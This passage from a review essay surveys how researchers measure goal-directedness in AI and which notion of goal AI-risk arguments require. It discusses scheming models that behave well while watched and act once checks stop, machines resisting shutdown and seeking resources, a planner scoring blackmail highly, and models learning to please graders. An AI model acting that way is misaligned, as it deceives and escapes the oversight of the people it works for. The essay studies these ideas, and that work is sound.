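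Kenton and colleagues say that for simple systems, the result of the test depends on whether it is applied to the finished system or to the process that produced it. If an engineer replaces the boiler with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat will still turn the cooler on whenever the room gets cold, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system usually fails the test once its engineers have frozen its weights, but the training process passes.

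If a test for goal-directedness includes the process that produced a system, its result depends partly on the system's history. Selection theorists also appeal to history, but this test considers how the process would have responded to a different world, as well as what it did in this one. A thermostat that lightning assembled in a swamp would fail because no such process produced it, while an identical one from a factory would pass.

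A language model may not need its training process to pass the test. If you tell a coding agent that the "publish" command now deletes the website, it will probably stop using the command, even though its weights haven't changed. Kenton and colleagues note that you can tell a human about a change in the same way. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition and describes it as a functional notion of agency rather than a phenomenal one, so passing wouldn't show that the model feels anything.

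The algorithm makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. If a robot assistant and its owner have exactly the same goal, it merges them into one agent. If one person can affect their own payoff only by influencing another person's decision, it doesn't label the first person as an agent. The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In a model of the mouse that leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes its goal.

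### A mouse that gets the cheese four times in five

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. They also objected that Kenton and colleagues' verdict depends on which facts the modeller labels as "mechanisms", a term that the earlier paper doesn't pin down. Their own measure asks how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing some goal predicts its behaviour. Calculating it takes four steps:

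1. Choose the decisions to examine and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.
2. For each average utility the system could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way.
3. Pick whichever of these policies best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a guess that treats all options as equally likely.

Suppose a mouse can smell whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and the utility function gives 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The policies from step 2 then all have the form

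P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β says how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 it might as well toss a coin, and as β grows it goes for the cheese almost every time. If the real mouse takes the cheese 80 percent of the time, the policy that predicts it best does the same, which requires e^(2β) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, or β = ln 2. The accuracy of that policy is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

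0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Predicting by coin toss has an accuracy of ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If a mouse always takes the cheese, the best policy predicts its moves perfectly and has an accuracy of 0, so the score is 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores 0 because no policy predicts its moves better than a coin toss.

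A mouse that is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, little more than a quarter of the maximum. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so ten independent choices like this one would allow a score of 6.9. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. This is the same symmetry as Armstrong and Mindermann's pair of minus signs. MacDermott and colleagues note that such scores could be made negative, but they leave them positive for simplicity. They add that positive scores fit the intuitive idea of measuring how likely it is that the mouse's results are an accident.

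They also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff, a goal and a wind that sometimes pushed the system towards the edge. Widening the goal from one square to three cut the score of an optimal policy from 37.8 to 16.8 (18.9 at four squares). The drop makes sense because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. But when the algorithm could choose the utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like that of a system that wanted only those squares. The best-scoring goal was therefore narrower than the one the researchers had used to compute the policy.

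At the extreme, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards producing its own text wouldn't be very informative. The score may also be misleadingly low if the measurement leaves out the outcome the system really pursues. For this reason, they treat the score as evidence about goal-directedness, and a low score as a lack of evidence.

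The measure is also based only on situations that occur. In the mazes where the exit was always the only green tile, "reach the exit" and "reach a green tile" would get identical scores, and only a maze with a grey exit would distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that combining their score with interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might help distinguish true goals from those that merely coincide with them.

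### Reading beliefs into a machine

These three measures can all treat a system as a black box. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at its internal states instead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state of the world and must infer it from observations. Biehl and Virgo ask whether each internal state of a machine with inputs and outputs can stand for a set of beliefs about such a world. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new beliefs are the ones Bayes' rule would give, and if there is some reward for which every output is the best action given those beliefs.

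In their example, the internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as the machine's confidence that the hidden world is in condition 1 rather than condition 2. The machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If m starts at 0.5, one input moves it to 0.648 and the other moves it to 0.12. The update formulas are written without reference to belief, but both results are exactly what Bayes' rule requires in a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's outputs also match his solution.

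Biehl and Virgo require a machine's beliefs about the world to be consistent but not necessarily correct, so a machine could meet their definition while connected to nothing. They also ignore how the machine came about. On the other hand, the machine has to update its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule and act optimally given those beliefs, which no person would manage for long. They don't offer the definition as a realistic account of living things.

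Any particular interpretation of a machine as goal-directed must meet strict conditions, but it is easy to find some interpretation that does. Any machine without randomness, such as the six-rule thermostat, can be interpreted as acting in a world whose hidden condition always matches the machine's own state, with a reward for giving whatever output the machine gives in that state. Under this interpretation, the thermostat is always certain of the hidden condition, always right about it, and always acts optimally. We therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that an interpretation exists, and a useful test would have to favour interpretations that mention something like a room. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), from the same line of research, drops internal states and interprets only the behaviour that an outsider can observe.

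### What each measure ignores

The table shows which changes to a system leave each verdict alone. For Biehl and Virgo, it assumes one particular interpretation.

| Measure | Different material | Different wiring | Different history | Different environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | same verdict | same, if the recorded behaviour is the same | same | can change, because which moves are best depends on it |
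| Kenton and colleagues | same | same, if the system would adapt in the same ways | same for the finished system; can change if its creation process counts | can change, because a system whose actions affect nothing fails |
| MacDermott and colleagues | same | same, if the policy is the same | same | can change, and the score is zero if the system can't affect the outcome |
| Biehl and Virgo | same | can change | same | same |

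None of the four measures depends on material as such, so in the same surroundings they would all give the same result for the novelist and her silicon copy. The researchers chose inputs that leave material out, so this isn't evidence that Searle was wrong. He could say that they are measuring as-if goals very precisely.

Block's lookup table would do well too, if its answers were good enough and covered enough situations. Even Biehl and Virgo's definition could include it, because the table has to keep track of everything that has happened in the conversation or game so far, and that record determines what an ideal reasoner would believe. Anyone who thinks the table has no goals needs a measure that depends on how a system arrives at its actions, not only on whether its states and actions fit together.

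### Do language models try as hard as they can?

A model that fails at a task may be perfectly willing and just not very good at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and score it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

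A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It isn't told their heights, but it can measure any block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10 percent each time. In a separate test, the researchers ask it only to estimate the height of one block, and they use its errors there to simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower averaging 15 centimetres, and the two tallest make one averaging 17. Suppose a model's measuring skill would get it to 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average 16.2. Its score is its actual gain over a random pair, 1.2 centimetres, divided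 by the 1.8 its skill would allow, or about 0.67.

In another task, the model divides blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible. In a harder version, it must build the towers while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model did each task 30 times with three blocks, 30 times with four and 30 times with five.

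Most of the models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and on the measuring tasks they came close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor tower without measuring them again.

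The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they faced the whole task at once, so the length of the conversation doesn't seem to be the main reason for the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked much the same across the four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

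This something may not be a lack of goal-directedness, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be weakly directed at building the tower or strongly directed at finishing quickly, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such background goals could compete with the task. Newer models have since replaced all eight. The study also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

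Later work has also started to look inside the models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good objectives as systems get more capable, because a system with other objectives might behave well whenever doing so served those objectives. If so, a measure based only on behaviour will work worst on the most capable systems.

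### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that whoever builds the model has already decided what counts as an agent and a goal.

Some of their objections are technical. Suppose a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it moves. Its behaviour then can't show whether it wants to fall in. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether MacDermott and colleagues' measure handles this case depends on what counts as affecting the outcome. If the only outcomes are falling in and not falling in, the score is zero, because every policy does equally well. That seems right for a measure of evidence, since the mouse's movements provide no evidence of what it wants.

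It is harder to say exactly what the goal is. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Would it be satisfied by cream cheese, cheese tomorrow, or legal ownership of the cheese? Experimenters can test whether the mouse accepts cream cheese, but they can't run every test, and some of these questions may have no answer.

Still, a measure can depend on how a system is described without depending on who does the measuring. A train's speed depends on whether it is measured against the ground or another train, but everyone who measures it against the ground gets the same answer. MacDermott and colleagues' score is relative in this harmless way, because two people who choose the same variables and utility function will get the same score. Orseau and colleagues' probability is closer to what Rajcic and Søgaard have in mind, because two observers who start with different assumptions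 can justifiably draw different conclusions from the same record.

They also object that the calculations become unmanageable when agents respond to one another. If two mice race for the same cheese, each has to work out what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes goals hard to measure, but it doesn't make them subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that the lack of a measurement isn't evidence that something doesn't exist.

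They argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different systems can pursue the same goal in completely different ways. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained another program to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

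The experiment shows less than that. Anyone could find out which task a network had learned by giving it a few examples to sort, so the difference between the networks was real even though that program couldn't find it in the weights. This is what a functionalist would expect of multiple realizability, since networks with the same function needn't have similar parts. (It is also doubtful that sorting points into two groups is a goal at all, for the reason that Butlin gave about AlexNet.)

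Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat the scores as useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings. As an alternative, they recommend putting AI agents into realistic simulations with other agents and watching for features such as persistence, without attributing goals to anything. That could well be a better way to find dangerous behaviour. But to recognize persistence when an agent changes its methods, an observer would need some idea of what outcome it kept working towards.

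## Which notion of goal do arguments about dangerous AI need?

In 2014 Searle used his theory of the mind to dismiss a warning about AI. He was reviewing *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. Searle wrote in The New York Review of Books that computers rising up and killing us was not a real danger, because they have no motivation. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes much of the argument. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on this danger, so it was hardly a neutral reader.) The argument goes roughly like this:

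1. A computer that set out on its own to destroy us would need a motive.
2. If we are to worry about such a computer, "the malicious motivation should be real".
3. Only something conscious can have a real motive.
4. Running a program doesn't make a computer conscious.
5. So we needn't worry that a computer will set out on its own to destroy us.

Searle accepts that computers can be dangerous. He agrees that behaviour is all we care about when a computer flies an aeroplane, and that somebody could program robots to kill every human they recognize. He only rules out a machine that kills people because of its own beliefs and desires.

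Searle's critics mostly attack step 2 of his argument. Bostrom had already said in a footnote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to his concerns, and Searle's review doesn't mention the footnote.

### A trading program with no malice

In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of automated decisions in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. As MIRI points out, the software was efficient at doing something its programmers hadn't intended, and it did so without malice toward the firm.

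The comparison with a simulated storm is misleading here because the storm isn't connected to any water. If someone wired it to sprinklers, it would soak people whenever it rained in the simulation. A trading program is connected to an exchange, a coding agent to a company's servers, and a chatbot to whoever reads its replies, so their outputs have real effects, whatever is going on inside them.

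Searle says the chess computer Deep Blue didn't literally play chess against Garry Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious of playing. MIRI asks us to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that could crush us. We would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at this, but we wouldn't care whether it counts as a chess player. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, argues more generally that the danger of AI is in its behaviour.

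Olle Häggström goes further and grants Searle's Chinese room argument. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, he notes that Searle thinks a computer could in principle duplicate all of a brain's outward behaviour. If a person can form a new desire to wipe out humanity, the duplicate can form a state with the same effect on behaviour, which Häggström calls a z-desire ("z" for zombie). Chess programs already have states like this. A program that adjusts itself by playing thousands of games may come to assign a high value to having both rooks on the c-file, although no programmer told it to. It will then move its rooks there, whether we call that state a desire or a z-desire.

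Searle's own concessions make his position awkward. *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) reports that in the review he again allowed for an artificial brain with the causal powers of a real one. Suppose one general gives command of an army to such a brain, and another gives command of an identical army to a computer that behaves exactly the same way. Searle would have to say that only the first army has a commander with real motives, even though both armies would attack the same towns.

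Consciousness could still matter if some abilities required it. MIRI concedes that we can't rule out that a machine would need something like human consciousness to plan as well as we do. But that would limit what unconscious machines can do, and Searle doesn't claim that such a limit exists.

These replies show that a machine without feelings could do terrible harm, but not that any machine is likely to. Knight Capital's software did not try to stop engineers from switching it off. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) makes a similar point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He is worried about systems that would work against the people trying to stop them. To expect this of a machine, we need some reason to think it would keep steering towards an outcome we don't want, and the reasons usually given involve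 its goals.

### Resources as a means

The best-known reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals make the same things useful. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a robot built to play chess would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off unless its designers prevented it. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would have a reason to take more computers, because they would let it calculate more decimals, and to keep people from switching it off, because that would end the calculation.

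The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, adds that such a system can do damage through whatever its objective leaves out. If the objective depends on only some of the quantities the system can affect, the system will often push the others to extremes. For example, an irrigation system whose objective is to maximize the harvest would take the last litre from a river to grow a few more grains of wheat, because an empty river doesn't lower its score.

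This argument needs more than a goal in the broadest sense. A thermostat could keep the room warm for longer if it had a spare battery, but it can't go and get one because it doesn't choose actions by predicting their results. The pi machine has to choose actions that way, and it needs enough information about computers and people to work out that they matter to its task, but it doesn't have to enjoy calculating pi.

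Russell's argument also reverses the explanation given in biological accounts of goals. Jonas thought that an organism has goals because it must keep itself going, whereas Russell expects a capable machine to keep itself going because it has a goal, and "not for [its] own sake". His argument requires only that the pi machine would calculate more decimals if it stayed on, which is true even if Jaeger and colleagues are right that nothing can matter to a system that can't perish.

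How strongly the argument applies depends on the goal. A machine that has to calculate a thousand decimals can finish almost at once and has little use for a second computer, while one that has to calculate as many as possible can always use more computers.

### Every behaviour maximizes something

Some people have argued that any very capable machine would have a goal of the dangerous kind, because its choices would be coherent. Suppose I prefer tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap a drink for one I prefer. After three swaps I have my original drink and three pennies fewer. A capable machine presumably wouldn't let people exploit it like this. Theorems show that an agent whose choices are coherent in the right ways acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. They infer that the machine will pursue whatever its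 utility function measures, and will seek resources to do so.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that this doesn't follow. The theorems don't restrict what a utility function can be about, so it can assign values to whole histories of the world. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. More money or computing power wouldn't increase its utility.

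*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) applies the same construction to a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. So coherence alone doesn't make something goal-directed in a way that should worry us. For that, the utility function has to be about an outcome that many different actions could promote, such as the number of decimals calculated. Whether a machine has such a utility function depends on how it works and doesn't follow from the theorems.

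### Close enough to planning

Carlsmith tries to do without utility functions. His argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are very capable, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how power over people would affect those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
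4. Some of them do seek power in this way, because of problems with their objectives, and cause enormous damage (more than a trillion dollars' worth, say).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 he put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. Premises 1, 3 and 4 involve objectives. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates two claims that premises 3 and 4 combine: that some capable systems will develop goals misaligned with ours, and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them.

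Carlsmith's example of planning is a person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. We usually think that such a person uses a picture of the world to work out what various actions would lead to, then picks one that gets them where they want to go. Some people doubt that brains work like this. Carlsmith replies that what brains do need only be "close enough" for us to predict behaviour by assuming they do, and he applies the same standard to machines. A machine needn't store an explicit objective, and its objectives may change with the circumstances.

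By this standard, the game-playing program AlphaGo is a planner and a thermostat isn't. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't a planner either, unless it does so to promote an objective of its own. But a planner can consist of parts that aren't planners. Carlsmith imagines a company run by several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides up the work. The combination is trying to make the company rich, even though no single program is.

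Objectives help explain why we should expect an AI system to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that we could simply talk about systems that cause catastrophes, but then we would lose that explanation. Better information would help a system that loses money on the stock market because it misjudged a share price, but it might make things worse if the system was aiming at something other than making money.

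Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say slightly more about what has to happen inside the system. In their terms, a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The clearest case is PlaNet, an agent with learned models of the current state of its environment, how actions change that state, and how much reward each state brings. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts their results and estimates the total reward from each. Their definition also covers a single neural network that does something equivalent without separate parts. How far existing networks did this was an open question when they wrote.

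PlaNet also shows why a wrong goal differs from a lack of skill. Improving its model of how actions change the world will reduce its mistakes, but if its model of reward is wrong, the same improvement will make it better at reaching the wrong outcome.

If anyone could build a lookup table like Block's that listed a power-seeking planner's response to every situation, it would meet Carlsmith's standard but wouldn't have goals in Ngo and colleagues' sense, because it predicts nothing. The table would still be no safer than the planner.

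Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also use "want" in an undemanding sense in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean that a machine would behave as if it wanted something, by steering persistently towards an outcome and getting around obstacles. They aren't predicting that it will have human passions.

### Searching on the inside

Hubinger and colleagues have the strictest definition. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Because the definition depends on internal structure, a bottle cap isn't an optimizer however well it holds water in, although the person who designed it was. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can't be an optimizer either, because it doesn't search.

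Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it could produce a network that is also an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and that this network's objective might match the training objective only during training. Like the maze network that headed for green tiles, it could then competently pursue something its designers never wanted.

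They give a toy model of when this is likely. Training can do a total of P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Making a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits, and training divides what is left among the N situations. The total for each situation is therefore

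(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose each bit of search uses ten bits, so that f(x) = 10x. With five kinds of situation, adding one bit of search gains one bit and loses two, so training does better to give the network fixed responses. With a hundred kinds, it gains one bit and loses only a tenth of a bit. The more varied the environment, the greater the advantage of producing a network that searches.

Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they are worried about optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective", and that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope give an example in which search doesn't seem sufficient. A hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate N possible plans for an operation, and a classifier trained on past cases to pick the plan least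 likely to lead to a malpractice suit. This system searches and has an explicit objective. As N grows, Belrose and Pope expect it to find plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room over and over and never operate, but they don't expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery.

This seems right about a classifier that only recognizes features of past plans. It is less reassuring about a system like PlaNet, which scores a plan by predicting what would happen if it carried the plan out. If such a system could predict that blackmail would prevent lawsuits, it would give blackmail a high score. So whether a system's search responds to what would really happen matters more than whether the system searches at all.

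### Six steps to the lever

Dennett would say that a machine has a goal if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming it does. Shah, commenting on a post about this idea, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), agreed that it explains what people mean by an agent, but objected that arguments about AI risk need something more. People who make these arguments predict that a machine will do something new and disastrous because it has the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means that the machine's behaviour has fitted a certain pattern, it is unclear why the pattern should continue in a situation unlike any we have seen, such as one in which the machine causes human extinction.

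Jack Koch, who wrote the post, answered that we can also require a good account of a machine's goals to predict what the machine does in unfamiliar situations. To find such an account, we would want it to mirror the causes of the machine's behaviour as closely as possible, which requires assumptions about the machine's architecture and training. Koch accepted that the intentional stance isn't enough to make the case for danger, but thought it clarifies what else the case needs. Shah agreed with all of this.

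*Two Tales of AI Takeover* illustrates the point with a rat. The rat has learned that when it hears a note, it can take three steps forward, push a lever and get food. An experimenter then moves the rat back so that the lever is six steps away. We are treating the rat as a set of fixed responses if we expect it to take three steps and paw at the air, and as having a goal if we expect it to take six steps and push the lever. Both descriptions fit everything the rat did in training.

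The essay says we should speak of goals only where a system has both internal coherence, so that its parts work towards the same end, and behavioural flexibility, so that it gets round obstacles. A cactus's spines help it survive, but the cactus isn't flexible, because it grows them even in a greenhouse, where nothing will eat it. An ant infected by a certain parasite isn't coherent, because it looks after itself for part of the day but climbs to the top of a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may swallow it.

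*Two Tales of AI Takeover* predicts that future AI systems will have both properties, because developers want assistants that keep helping when something goes wrong. But it argues that these properties aren't enough for a takeover. The takeover stories it examines also assume that training gives a system preferences about the world that hold in every context and extend beyond the current task, and that the system makes plans to satisfy them. An assistant could be very good at getting around obstacles for a user and have no preference about what happens after the conversation.

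### Counting schemers

The argument about scheming relies on the strongest notion of a goal. A scheming AI behaves well in training because it expects this to help it get power later. So it must have a goal about what happens after training, and that goal must last until then. It must also know that it is in training and plan accordingly.

Carlsmith examined this possibility in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. One argument he considers is that almost any long-term goal could lead a system to scheme, and that a schemer would score well in training whatever its goal was. Systems that don't scheme need much more specific goals to score well. So there are "more" possible schemers, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to find one.

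Belrose and Pope respond by applying the same reasoning to a network that researchers trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, and nearly every function that fits the 992 examples gets most of the others wrong, so the reasoning implies that the network should have failed on new sums. But such networks do learn to add. Training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the examples, so we can't infer what it will produce by counting them.

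Belrose and Pope also suspect that people find the counting argument plausible because they are goal realists, who think of a goal as a distinct thing inside the machine that explains its behaviour. On this picture, training puts a goal into a slot, and the rest of the machine serves to achieve it. Belrose and Pope are goal reductionists. They think that a network learns many responses to many contexts, that talk of its goals just summarizes those responses, and that we should therefore predict its goals from the behaviour in its training data. Belrose later described this part of the essay as a fallback for readers who still want to use counting. If counting is a bad way to predict what training produces, the argument fails whatever goals are.

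Carlsmith admitted that his favoured version of the argument isn't rigorous, but he wasn't persuaded that it is worthless. The fact that training finds networks that can add shows that it is more likely to produce some kinds of network than others, but doesn't obviously show that it favours networks that don't scheme. He also thought that the reductionist view risks leaving out the familiar way in which goals explain behaviour. If I buy a ticket to New York, part of the explanation is that I want to go there, and that I have in mind both this goal and how the ticket helps. If AI systems pursue goals the way strategic people do, their goals explain their behaviour too. But he agreed that if models are goal-directed only in a much weaker sense, scheming becomes a far stranger hypothesis.

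I think Belrose and Pope are right about counting arguments, but that goal realism matters less than they suggest. To scheme, a model has to behave well while people are checking, notice when they have stopped, and then do something that its earlier good behaviour made possible. A reductionist can describe all of this as a pattern in the model's behaviour, without assuming that it stores a goal separately. Reductionists have less reason to expect this pattern than a goal realist does, because training never rewarded the last step. But models learn from a huge amount of human writing, which is full of people who wait for the right moment to act. Belrose and Pope consider it a major open question which patterns in the training data will become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

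### The weakest notion that will do

The table gives the least that would make each argument's claim about goals true, and something that doesn't have it.

| Argument | Weakest notion of goal that will do | Something that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | choosing actions by where they lead, with some idea of what resources are good for | a thermostat |
| Learned optimizers (Hubinger and colleagues) | coherent pursuit of an outcome outside training, whether or not by explicit search | a bottle cap |
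| Power-seeking planners (Carlsmith) | behaviour that we can predict by assuming the system plans with a model of the world | a program that writes plans on request |
| Internally represented goals (Ngo and colleagues) | predicting outcomes and consistently favouring some of them | a lookup table |
| Wanting (Yudkowsky and Soares) | steering towards an outcome past a wide range of obstacles | a cactus |
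| Scheming | a lasting preference about what happens after training, and a plan that takes training into account | an assistant that cares only about the current task |

None of the entries in the middle column requires the system to feel anything. Even if Searle is right that programs never produce real motives, and Smithies is right that desire requires pleasure, every entry could still be true of some machine. The entries don't depend on the system's history either, so two networks with identical weights and the same connections to the world are equally dangerous.

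All six arguments require a system to keep steering towards an outcome when its circumstances change, including in circumstances its training never covered. Past behaviour can't guarantee this, since the rat's past behaviour was the same whether it was going to take three steps or six. The difference lay in how the rat's brain worked, and in a machine it lies in how the parts affect one another, which Chalmers calls causal topology. The material matters only if it limits which of these patterns are possible or how fast they run.

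So the goals in these arguments are more like computation than like wetness, though the damage they could lead to is physical. If somebody made a silicon copy of a dictator and gave it the same army, the neighbouring countries would have as much to fear from it as from the original, whether or not the copy really wanted their land.

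## What have experiments shown about the goals of current AI systems?

An experimenter could find out what the rat had learned by moving it further from the lever. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by changing what it has to do to reach an outcome and checking whether it still reaches it. The models all run on computer chips, so these experiments can't show whether goals depend on material. But they can provide evidence about whether a model has the kind of state that functionalists and most arguments about dangerous AI require, one that lasts and combines with the model's information to produce action.

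### Parrots and property rights

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. One pair was receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate the probability of each choice.

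They then tried to fit these probabilities to a scale. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model should choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models gave answers that fitted a scale better, and they were less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three choices are cycles. The largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and they report that some models value themselves over humans.

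Dennett would probably accept this as a real pattern, because a scale with only 1,000 numbers approximates a model's choices among all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes. The result also supports the claim that large models have preferences, if a preference is just a ranking. It is weaker evidence that they have desires, because their answers had no consequences. A well-read person could rank the same outcomes quite consistently on behalf of a bishop or a venture capitalist without sharing their desires.

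The format could also affect the ranking. A model that can only answer "A" or "B" can't report having no preference. And because the researchers pooled the answers from both orders, a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between every pair of options.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested a related kind of stability, in the cultural values that models express in surveys. They found that the answers varied a lot with the format of the questions, and that a model's position on some cultural dimensions poorly predicted its position on others. This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, who asked about different things, but it does mean that a model's ranking can be coherent within one format and still differ in another. If a model preferred the parrot in a multiple-choice question and the property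 rights in an essay, we would have little reason to expect either preference to guide what it did as an agent.

### What does the grader want?

Reinforcement learning can leave the goals of real systems as ambiguous as those of the maze networks. In one well-known case, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features were a major influence on how the agents behaved there.

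Language models raise a similar problem. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, so the model might learn to do either what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. The two goals lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing company Apollo Research, generate thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts. These might say, for example, that the grader gives higher marks to code that builds lists with a compact expression called a comprehension, whereas users prefer an ordinary loop. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents that say the reverse. Then they give both copies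 coding tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions:

gap = rate (grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − rate (grader likes loops, users like comprehensions)

If the rates were 70 and 30 percent, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. The documents also have to state the users' preference, because a model that learned only that the grader liked comprehensions might infer that users liked them too. It might then write comprehensions to please the users.

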